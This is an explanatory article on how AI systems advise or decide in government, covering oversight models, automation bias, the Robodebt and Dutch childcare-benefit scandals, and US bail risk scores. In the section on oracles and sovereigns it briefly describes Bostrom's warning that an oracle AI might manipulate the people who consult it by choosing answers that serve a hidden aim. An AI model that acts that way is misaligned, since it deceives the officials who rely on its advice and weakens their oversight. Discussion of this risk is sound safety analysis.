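# AI in government decisions: advising, deciding and the use of force

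## What it means for AI to advise, to decide and to use force

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that sorts, predicts, ranks or plans, in work that leads to decisions about people. A tax office may use it to pick returns for audit, a court to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and an army to find targets. The practice is older than chatbots. Since 1995, the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit has run an AI program that looks for money laundering. With some systems an official reads the output and then decides, while with others a payment stops or a fine goes out before any official has looked at the case. Many systems fall between these two, and an agency that says a human is involved often doesn't make clear which arrangement it has. Telling them apart requires knowing who holds the legal power to decide, how much of the outcome the software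 determines in practice, and who could stop it in time.

### The steps of a decision

A good deal of work comes before and after the signature that usually marks an official decision. In a hypothetical case, a tax office suspects a shop owner of hiding income and has the power to freeze her bank account.

| Step | In the tax office | What a machine can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Gather facts | Collect returns, bank records and tips | Match records across databases, summarise documents |
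| Predict | Judge how likely it is that the owner hides income | Compute a risk score |
| Frame options | Settle what the office might do: a letter, an audit, a freeze | Draft and rank the options, or leave some out |
| Choose | Pick one | Recommend an option, or select it |
| Carry out | Order the bank to freeze the account | Send the order |
| Review | Hear the owner's objection, look for repeated errors | Sort objections, search past cases for anomalies |

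The table adapts an older engineering scheme. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into information acquisition, information analysis, the selection of a decision or action, and its implementation. "Selection" there covers both framing the options and choosing among them. In government it helps to separate the two, because different people or systems may do them. An official who picks between a letter and a freeze has a real choice, but whoever listed the options has already ruled out the audit. The table also adds review, because the original scheme was designed for an operator and a machine, while a tax office also owes the shop owner a way to contest what it did.

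A machine can do one step entirely and leave the next to a person. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), a study of how much a machine should show its user, argues that well-judged trust matters more at the deciding and acting steps than at earlier ones, because at those later steps the person typically just complies or refuses. That seems right for an operator who can check the machine's information by looking out of the window, but an official mostly sees the file. If the software fails to retrieve the letter in which the shop owner explained a large deposit, the official cannot weigh it and has no reason to suspect it exists.

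### Approval, veto and supervision

A system has an *advisory role* when its output goes to a person who holds the legal power to decide and who must act before anything happens. Software that sorts information, ranks options or proposes actions for that person is often called a decision-support system. A system has an *executive role* when its output takes effect without a further human decision in the individual case.

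Parasuraman and his co-authors divided the range between full human control and full automation into levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that this one step gives the person a different kind of role, because the computer now acts even if the person does nothing. A person who must approve the action is commonly called a *human in the loop*, and one who can veto it a *human on the loop*.

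The difference is clear when the tax official is out sick. If each freeze needs her approval, the bank receives no orders that day. If she only has a veto, every account on the list freezes at the deadline.

In a still looser form, people supervise the system but don't review individual cases. An auditor reads last week's log and lowers the threshold for next week, or a minister sets limits in advance on what the software may do. Baum and Laux distinguish forms of oversight by whether someone can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. An official who reviews the whole week's freezes on Friday, before any order is sent, can still veto each of them, but an auditor who reads the same list on Monday is too late to stop them.

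Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are unreliable in practice. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) describes a hospital model that decides who is eligible for emergency care, and uses "human-over-the-loop" for a nurse who must approve or override the output before anyone acts. Most writers would call that nurse "in the loop". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts automated credit decisions as "on the loop" so long as a person can override them afterwards, although an applicant who is refused in January and wins an appeal in March has gone two months without the loan. It is safer to classify a system by whether its decision takes effect when nobody intervenes.

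Speed is the usual reason for replacing human approval with a veto. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends that people approve separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and supervise the system where they may decide too slowly. If a system acts fast enough, people have no time to use even the veto. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts before the driver could object, so people can control only its settings.

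### Formal authority and practical influence

Two more terms help show who really decides. *Formal authority* is the power that law or rank gives a person or body to make a decision. *Practical influence* is how far a system's output determines the outcome, whoever holds formal authority. One could, at least in principle, measure this influence by changing the risk score while keeping the shop owner's file the same, and counting how often the official's decision changes.

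*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of the Chinese court to trace the gap between the right to decide and actual control over decisions. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors sent military orders to regional commanders through palace eunuchs to get them there faster. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to decide which reports reached the emperor early and which waited. This let them influence which problems he treated as urgent, even though he kept the right to decide everything. Niu sees the modern counterpart in software that retrieves documents, ranks them and drafts the recommendation, because approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it.

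The paper's historical evidence is suggestive, but its statistical evidence is weaker. Niu compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that more capable and more digitised states had fewer publicly visible AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu takes this as consistent with failures in competent offices going unseen by the public, but the figures would look the same if those states actually had fewer failures.

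A government can also have authority over an AI system without being able to check it. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) note that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. They also argue for a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must stay answerable however good the machines become. In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the lawyer Arthur Sidney writes that an individual reviewer may satisfy the formal requirement for human oversight but lack the information, expertise, time or institutional backing to challenge the system. He wants agencies to name an official who can suspend the system altogether, not just reject one recommendation.

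### Two hundred recommendations a day

Suppose the tax office's software recommends 200 freezes a day and one official must approve or reject each one. On paper, the system is purely advisory and has a human in the loop, but in an eight-hour day she has only 2.4 minutes per case if she takes no breaks.

Her override rate, the share of recommendations she rejects, means little unless one also knows how often the software is wrong. At 1% she rejects two of the day's 200 recommendations, and most people would suspect her of rubber-stamping. At 30% she rejects 60, which looks like independent judgment. If 20 of the 200 are mistaken, then at 1% she lets at least 18 wrongful freezes through. If only two are mistaken and she rejects both, she has caught every error. At 30%, with 20 mistakes, at least 40 of her 60 rejections are of sound recommendations, and she may still have missed some of the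 mistaken ones. Some of her rejections may also come from leniency towards owners who remind her of her own family.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, an override rate of 30%. It also cites work in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, and other work in which race helped predict when judges departed from the advice, so a high override rate can reflect skill or prejudice.

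The average of 2.4 minutes per case is no more conclusive. She could spend one minute on each of 180 easy cases and 15 minutes on each of the other 20, which might be enough if she picks the right 20. If she relies on the software's own warnings to pick them, she will spend only one minute on each case where the software makes an error without warning.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss errors that the machine does not flag. Parasuraman and Riley call this over-reliance a misuse of automation that can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation.

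To find out what the official is doing, the office needs evidence about individual cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend and their training, along with case reviews, because a high correction rate does not prove good oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Its remedies include having the official record a judgment before she sees the recommendation, asking her for a written reason whether she agrees or disagrees, and auditing a sample of the agreements. The audit is probably the most informative, since any wrongful freezes she approved will be among the cases where she agreed with the software. All of these measures take time, which the office limits by giving her 200 cases a day.

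### Coercive power

The bank obeys the freezing order because courts and police can enforce it. *Coercive power* is the state's power to compel by taking property, detaining, policing or using armed force. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. He thought force was the means peculiar to states, though not their main way of governing, and that anyone else had a right to use it only as far as the state allowed. On that account, a contractor's drone or a police force's software has no right of its own to compel anyone, and any force it uses depends on the state's permission.

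Weber also distinguished the duty of a civil servant from that of a political leader. A civil servant may protest against an order, but if her superiors insist, she must carry it out conscientiously. A political leader is personally responsible for what he does and cannot transfer that responsibility. A leader who delegates a decision to another person, body or machine therefore has less work to do but is still responsible for the decision.

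Errors in coercion are harder to undo than errors in advice or services. If the software gives bad advice and the official rejects it, the shop owner never hears of it. If an agency wrongly withholds a benefit, it can pay the arrears, though the family may have gone into debt meanwhile. It can also unfreeze the shop's account, but the shop may already have closed. A court can compensate a man for three months in jail, but it cannot give him back the time, and nobody can undo a killing. People subject to coercion also have fewer ways to limit the damage, since they cannot decline the decision or go elsewhere. Someone who has been killed cannot object, so the agency may never learn that it was wrong. A decision can also kill without any use of force, for example if a model wrongly bars a patient from emergency care.

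Appeals work tolerably well where the state can restore what it took. Where it cannot, any useful check has to come before the order goes out, and it matters a great deal whether the order requires an official's approval or proceeds unless she vetoes it. An inattentive official with a veto lets a wrongful strike go ahead by doing nothing, whereas an approval rule would require her to do something, even if only to click.

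### Oracles and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) made a similar distinction for hypothetical AI far more capable than people. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out one command and then waits for the next. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly long-range goals. The oracle resembles a system in an advisory role and the sovereign resembles one in an executive role, but the match is loose. Software that only freezes accounts above a fixed score has an executive role, but its mandate is far too narrow for it to be a sovereign.

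Bostrom warns against assuming that an oracle is the safe choice. An oracle may manipulate the people who consult it by choosing answers that serve a hidden aim. Bostrom also points out, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, that an operator may misuse the answers even if the oracle works as intended. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, likewise grants that owners could use oracles for selfish or destructive ends.

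An operator can misuse AI that falls far short of superintelligence. A government could ask an ordinary system which residents of a city are most likely to organise a strike, and where they live. The system only answers, and an official with full legal authority reads the answer and signs the arrest warrants. Every human check on the software could work perfectly without preventing this, and a more accurate system would do more harm.

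## Welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands: an automated decision and a risk score

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government claimed unlawful welfare debts from more than 400,000 people, using a computer program to calculate the amounts. Over roughly the same years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, using a scoring model to help choose whom to investigate. The Australian program had an executive role, because a debt could arise and collection could begin without any official looking at the case. In the Netherlands officials decided who had committed fraud, so formally the model only advised them.

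Australia's Robodebt scheme matched two sets of records and applied a fixed rule, so it was not AI in today's sense. This makes it a good case for studying what happens when an agency removes officials from its decisions. If a trained model makes wrong decisions, the cause may be skewed training data, a poor prediction or the lack of a human check, and it is hard to tell afterwards which. Robodebt had no training data and made no predictions, so the first two causes can be ruled out. The comparison with the older system is still imperfect, because the government lowered its standard of proof when it removed the officials.

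### Income averaging

Australians on income support report what they earn each fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on it. The tax office receives yearly totals from employers. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had compared these records for years to find people who under-reported their earnings. Its older system flagged about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 of them. By one estimate, Robodebt, the newer automated system, could send 20,000 notices a week.

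The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the procedure. The program divided a recipient's employment income for a tax year evenly over the year's fortnights. If the average exceeded what she had reported for a fortnight, the department asked her to show that she had not under-reported. If she did not, the department demanded repayment of the part of her benefit that the supposed extra income would have cost her.

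Suppose a student works full-time from July, when the Australian tax year begins, until December. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Then she starts a course and lives on a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting each fortnight that she earned nothing.

| | Each of 13 fortnights at work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
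| What averaging attributes to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

Under a simple invented rule, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. With earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to A$400 less each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she seems to owe A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

The mistake was to treat a yearly total as evidence of when the student earned the money, though the tax office's total and the arithmetic were both correct. A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, and hid it from Centrelink during the 13 fortnights he spent on benefit, would have the same tax record and really would owe A$5,200. No program could distinguish the two cases from the yearly figure alone, but the student's payslips would quickly show when she earned the money.

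Averaging could also understate a debt. Under the invented rule, someone who secretly earned A$2,000 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefit, and nothing in the rest of the year, was entitled to no benefit. He owes A$7,800, but averaging would again give A$5,200.

Income averaging works only for people whose pay hardly varies. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an academic who reported to the later public inquiry, points out that many people who need income support don't have steady pay or work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The program's errors fell mostly on people with irregular work, even though it had no field for race or class and nobody had to be prejudiced to run it.

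Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but the inquiry found that they did so fairly rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. A student whose payslips had gone missing, for example, might well accept an average as a fair estimate. Under Robodebt, the department used the average as its only evidence against people who had not agreed to its use.

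### The burden of proof

A government that claims someone owes it money normally has to prove it. Robodebt shifted that burden to the recipient. The department had only a discrepancy between two records, and the recipient had to explain it. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might need payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier. Some of the debts were older than the period for which the tax office tells Australians to keep records.

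The recipient was the only human with a veto, in the sense used earlier for officials. If she did nothing, the debt stood. She might do nothing because she had moved and never saw the letter, or because she assumed the government had calculated the debt correctly. Unlike an official with a veto, she did not have the agency's files and was not paid to check them, and she was often ill, poor or out of work.

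Debt collection made the reversal worse. The department sent debt collectors after people and took their tax refunds to pay off alleged debts, so they could lose money before they had persuaded anyone to look at their payslips. Some people had to make repayments while they were still contesting the debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it.

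### The missing legal basis

The law required Centrelink to work out a person's entitlement from what she earned in the fortnight concerned, which an average does not show. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle, and the committee approved it.

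The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they prepared that proposal. It classed this as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four of the six people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

By the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that averaging gave wrong results and might be illegal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry, and called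 this serious corrupt conduct too. The commission didn't refer either official for prosecution, because their admissions to it could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, reviewing individual debts, rejected the use of averaging in numerous first-tier decisions. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept sending the same kind of notice to everybody else. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency identify rulings with wide legal significance and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions. Both proposals suggest how a department could repeatedly lose on the same point without changing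 its practice.

A case in the Federal Court ended the scheme. The department had taken the tax refund of Deanna Amato, a woman in Melbourne, towards a debt that it had calculated by averaging, and Victoria Legal Aid helped her to challenge it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government conceded the case without a trial, consenting to court orders that Amato's debt had no valid basis. By then it had run the scheme for more than four years without defending averaging at a full hearing in that court. People often describe *Amato* as the ruling that found Robodebt unlawful, which is accurate but leaves out the government's concession.

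The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, wrote in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that she had expected to find out how the department came to use such a "patently unreliable" method without other evidence. She was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

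### Refunds, compensation and reform

Published figures for robodebt differ, mainly because they count different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) counts only what the government collected, more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

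The scheme raised far less than the government had projected, even before the refunds. The projected savings were A$1.5 billion, but by September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million to recoup A$785 million, a net gain of A$179 million. It then had to return most of what it had collected.

In 2020 the government promised to refund the debts and settled a class action. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, press reports put its value at about A$1.8 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts that nobody had lawfully owed. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Holmes had argued against a general compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex. According to SBS, she preferred to raise the rate of income support.

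The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in general, with a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation on the department's website, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit such systems, including for fairness and bias. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a Services Australia guide for its staff.

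Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits a government to little. The government acted faster on the more specific reforms. Budget proposals must now include a statement of whether they need a change in the law, and the Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealings with the Ombudsman. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on a general framework for automation in November 2024. From December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act passed in 2024 will require many organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose how they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people.

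Disclosure probably wouldn't have saved many people from Robodebt. The rule was simple enough that outsiders worked it out within months of the full launch, and the department kept using it for almost three more years. Publishing it before the launch might have started the argument earlier. An auditor would have been more useful, particularly one who could see the 2014 legal advice. But the recommendation gives the auditor power to monitor and audit the system, and doesn't mention a power to suspend it.

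### The Dutch risk score

The Dutch government reimburses part of what parents spend on childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so some parents always have to return a surplus. In 2013, after several years of political pressure over welfare fraud, the tax authority, which runs the benefit, adopted what it called a risk classification model to look for incorrect claims.

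Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, relying largely on an investigation that the Dutch Data Protection Authority published in 2020. The tax authority built the model by comparing past applications it had classed as correct with those it had classed as incorrect. The more a new application resembled the "incorrect" ones, the higher its risk score. The model used several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points depending on its weight, and an application's score was the sum of the points for the factors whose criteria it met. The model also had a self-learning element, so it could adjust itself from experience without a programmer writing in each change.

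One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, which Amnesty rejected. The government's argument is hard to accept, because a model that scores Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently still sorts people by nationality, even if it treats Ghanaians and Germans alike.

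The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. A civil servant reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand and had the power to label the parent a fraudster. When the model selected an application for review, the authority immediately suspended the family's payments, before the investigation had found anything, which could leave parents unable to pay the nursery. By the test of what happens when nobody intervenes, the model therefore had an executive role in stopping payments and an advisory role in deciding guilt.

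The reviewing official saw that an application had a high score but was not told why. If he had known that citizenship had contributed to it, he could have discounted that part, or at least asked whether it was legal. Instead, he had to find out what was wrong with a file that the system had marked as suspicious. Under the rules of the time, even a missing signature counted as a problem, so a diligent official would quite often have found something, and each discovery would have made the score look justified. Researchers have since run experiments on how Dutch civil servants respond to algorithmic advice.

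Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, published odds ratios showing how the fraud checks affected people of foreign descent. A ratio of 1 would mean that they had the same odds of selection as other recipients, and a higher ratio means that they had higher odds.

| Check or label | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
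| Selection for a high allowance combined with high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigation by CAF, a team that pursued suspected organised fraud | 16.10 | not available |
| Label of deliberate intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry on the tax authority's fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

An odds ratio of 8.39 is close to "eight times as likely" only when selection is rare. If the model picked 1% of other parents, it would pick about 7.8% of parents of foreign descent. If it picked 10% of other parents, it would pick about 48% of those of foreign descent, a little under five times the rate. The ratios also can't show how much of the gap came from the citizenship factor, since the groups may have differed in income, family size or hours of childcare.

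The second row shows one way income affected selection. The allowance covered a larger share of childcare costs for poorer families, so they received more than richer families for the same hours at the same nursery and were more likely to be selected by a check aimed at high allowances.

CAF has the largest ratio, and there investigators and their leads probably mattered more than the model. Other evidence about tax authority staff supports this. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, although the original suspects made up less than 3% of them. Officials also searched their databases by nationality in other cases, and some referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". None of this required a model, but a model built from such an office's past judgments would tend to reproduce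 its habits, and the citizenship factor made that easier.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

A parent whom the authority labelled a fraudster could lose future benefits and have to repay all those she had already received, easily tens of thousands of euros, even if her mistake was trivial. According to Amnesty International, the errors that were enough included a missing signature on the nursery contract and a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution.

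Suppose two families each spend €12,000 a year on childcare and both forget to sign the contract. The benefit covers a third of the richer family's costs, about €4,000, and 96% of the poorer family's, or €11,520. If the authority demands the full benefit back, the poorer family owes nearly three times as much for the same mistake and has less money to repay it.

Families could normally repay in instalments. But the authority assumed, without checking, that a parent had acted with deliberate intent or gross negligence if it had labelled her a fraudster and she had either received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. She then could not get an instalment plan. Both families in the example are above the €3,000 threshold and would have to pay at once. According to the parliamentary committee that later investigated the affair, the authority used the threshold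 simply to get through thousands of applications for payment plans faster. The result was much like an automated decision, although it came from an office policy rather than the risk model.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authority asked them for more evidence but would not tell them which document it considered missing or false, so they couldn't correct the error even if they had the right document. The authority also had a financial reason to keep pursuing them, since it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some went bankrupt.

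Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, read the law as requiring full repayment, even though the courts had ample time and independence to consider a softer reading.

The parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the entire cabinet resigned in January 2021. The cabinet also admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had been paid. In 2026 the Netherlands still had a state secretary for redress in the affair. Fraud profiling also remained in dispute. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients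 of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### What a reviewer could have changed

In Australia, an official with the student's file could have cancelled her A$5,200 debt in half an hour by asking for payslips or phoning the employer. Such checks were possible, since staff using the older matching system had investigated discrepancies found in the same kind of data. The match between tax and benefit records was useful for showing staff where to look. It became harmful when the department treated a discrepancy as proof of a debt.

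Having an official review each debt would have helped only if she had permission to reject the average as evidence and time to get better evidence. An official told to confirm that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000 would have approved the student's debt, and so would one whose managers assured her that averaging was lawful. At half an hour each, reviewing 20,000 notices a week would alone have taken 10,000 hours a week, or more than 260 full-time staff, and much of the expected saving came from not paying for that work.

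Robodebt was unlawful because its policy was to use averages as the only proof, and that would have broken the law even if a clerk had done the division. The program did what its designers specified, so it is a little misleading to call Robodebt a software failure. Automation made the policy cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed the person most likely to have noticed that a student's earnings had stopped in December.

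The Dutch tool was also at fault because its citizenship factor helped determine which files officials reviewed. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents, and 100 in each group have forgotten a signature. The model sends 50 Dutch files and 400 foreign ones to review, picking at random within each group. Fair officials who make no mistakes will then find five missing signatures among the Dutch parents and 40 among the foreign ones, so foreign parents will receive eight times as many penalties.

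If the tax authority then used those findings as new examples of incorrect applications, foreign parents would seem eight times as prone to error. The authority would see that the rate was 10% in both groups only if it divided the number of errors by the number of files reviewed. An individual reviewer cannot do this, because he sees only the files that reach him. To find the bias, the authority would have to compare these parents with parents the model did not select, for example by reviewing a random sample of low-scoring applications.

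The repayment rule was a separate problem. If the authority had deleted the citizenship factor or chosen files by lottery, it would have spread its investigations more evenly, but a low-income parent with a missing signature would still have owed €11,520. With a proportionate rule and the same biased model, foreign parents would still have faced more investigations and suspended payments, but far fewer of them would have gone bankrupt over a missing signature. Changing the law would probably have prevented more of the financial ruin, but only changing the model and the officials' own searches would have addressed the discrimination.

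Letting the model make the final decision would not have helped in either case. In the Netherlands, it would have moved the power to label people as fraudsters from officials who talked of an "Antillean nest" to a system that added points to a person's risk score for having a foreign passport. Australia's Robodebt applied the same rule to everyone, with no prejudiced official involved, and was consistently wrong about people with uneven earnings.

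A conscientious official inside either scheme could have helped some of the people whose files she handled, but could not have changed the rule. Colleen Taylor, an employee of the Australian department, raised concerns internally in 2017, but the scheme ran for two more years. The government later honoured her for raising those concerns.

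## Risk scores for judges: does advice reproduce human bias?

In the Dutch benefits affair, officials' past judgments helped to build the risk model, and officials then used its scores when deciding which parents to call fraudsters. Critics of advisory AI argue from cases like this that keeping people in command lets human bias in at several points. A system learns from records that people made, so if the police searched one group more than another, the records will show more offences in that group. The person advised can follow the advice when it fits their prejudices and ignore it when it doesn't. Whoever commands the system also sets its aim, which may be unfair, such as looking for fraud only among the poor. These critics conclude that human approval doesn't remove the bias, and that the software may make a prejudiced decision look objective.

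The strength of the argument depends on what "reproduce" means. If it means only that some bias survives, hardly anyone would disagree, since nobody expects a risk score to eliminate a judge's prejudice. If it means that decisions stay as biased as they were without the system, the argument could be wrong in either direction, because advice might narrow or widen the gap between two groups. The useful comparison is with the same officials deciding without the software, rather than with a hypothetical unbiased official.

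American courts are a good place to make that comparison because judges have used risk scores for years, courts record what released defendants do next, and in some places chance largely determines which judge hears a case. The law also sets a fairly narrow aim for bail decisions, so studying them shows more about the effects of biased records and biased use than about the effect of biased aims.

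### From old cases to a number

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. She can release him on a promise to return, or demand *cash bail*, a deposit he must pay before he leaves. If he can't pay, he stays in jail even though no court has convicted him. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime if she releases him.

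Designers build a risk score by recording what courts knew about past defendants when judges released them, and what happened afterwards. They then assign points to the facts associated with missed court dates or new arrests. For example, a score might give a defendant three points for missing a hearing in the past two years, two for having another charge pending and two for being under 23. A 21-year-old man with a recent missed hearing and a pending charge would have seven points. If 30 of every 100 past defendants with seven points missed court, the designers would put his risk of missing court at 30%. That figure is based on people who resemble him in those three respects, so it would be the same even if he had missed his hearing because he was in hospital.

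Real scores can be almost as simple. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe one from a large mid-Atlantic city. It gives up to 30 points for the risk of a new arrest and up to 73 for the risk of missing court, and sorts each total into one of six levels. It recommends detention for anyone at the top level for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. These points predicted misconduct nearly as well as a far more elaborate machine-learning model. *Psychological AI* recommends rounding a model's weights even if that loses some precision. It also reports that COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Its secrecy is hard to justify if it adds so little accuracy, because a defendant can't check a hidden formula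 for mistakes.

A score turns into a recommendation only when someone chooses a cut-off. If a county recommends cash bail above a 20% risk, the 21-year-old has to pay, but with a cut-off of 35%, he goes home. The choice depends on how many people the county is willing to jail to prevent one missed hearing, which statistics can't determine.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A defendant held in jail cannot skip his hearing, so the court never learns whether he would have. Records of misconduct therefore cover only the defendants judges released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes it to data that come from the same decisions the new system is supposed to improve.

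Selective labels can mislead the people who build a score. Suppose judges jail most homeless defendants and release only those whose relatives promise to bring them to court. Nearly all of those released turn up because their relatives bring them, but the records don't mention the relatives. A score built on these records would treat homelessness as a sign of reliability.

They also make it hard to compare a judge with a score. Say a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and six of them miss court. The score would also release 60, including 45 whom she released, and four of those 45 missed court. She jailed the other 15, so we can't know whether they would have turned up. The score's total could be anywhere from four, if all 15 would have turned up, to 19, if none would have, compared with the judge's six. Angelova and colleagues had the same problem with real data. Without using the way cases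 reached judges, they could only say that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the score.

One way around this problem is to compare strict and lenient judges. When cases are assigned at random, both see similar defendants, so a lenient judge's records show how some of the people a strict judge would have jailed behave once released. Kleinberg and co-authors used this method in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict misconduct and simulated the results of letting it choose whom to jail. In one simulation, it cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. It could make such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

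No judge used that algorithm, though. The simulation shows what a good score might achieve if judges always followed it, but in practice judges often don't follow the scores they receive.

### Kentucky's unequal leniency

In 2011, Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, according to The Intercept (2020). A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations.

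Albright (2023) studies how these recommendations changed judges' behaviour. From June 2011 the state recommended against money bail for defendants below a certain risk score. Albright estimates the effect using the fact that the recommendation applied only below the cut-off and only after that date, and finds that in borderline cases a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, a plain-language account of the research, stresses that the recommendations changed decisions even where the predictions of risk did not.

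Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge from blame. A judge who releases a defendant on her own judgment takes the blame if he attacks someone, but if the state's tool recommended his release, she can point to the recommendation. On this account, advice can change a decision without telling the judge anything new about the defendant.

Elections may also affect how judges use risk scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A more accurate score wouldn't remove this effect, because the effect comes from judges' fear of blame.

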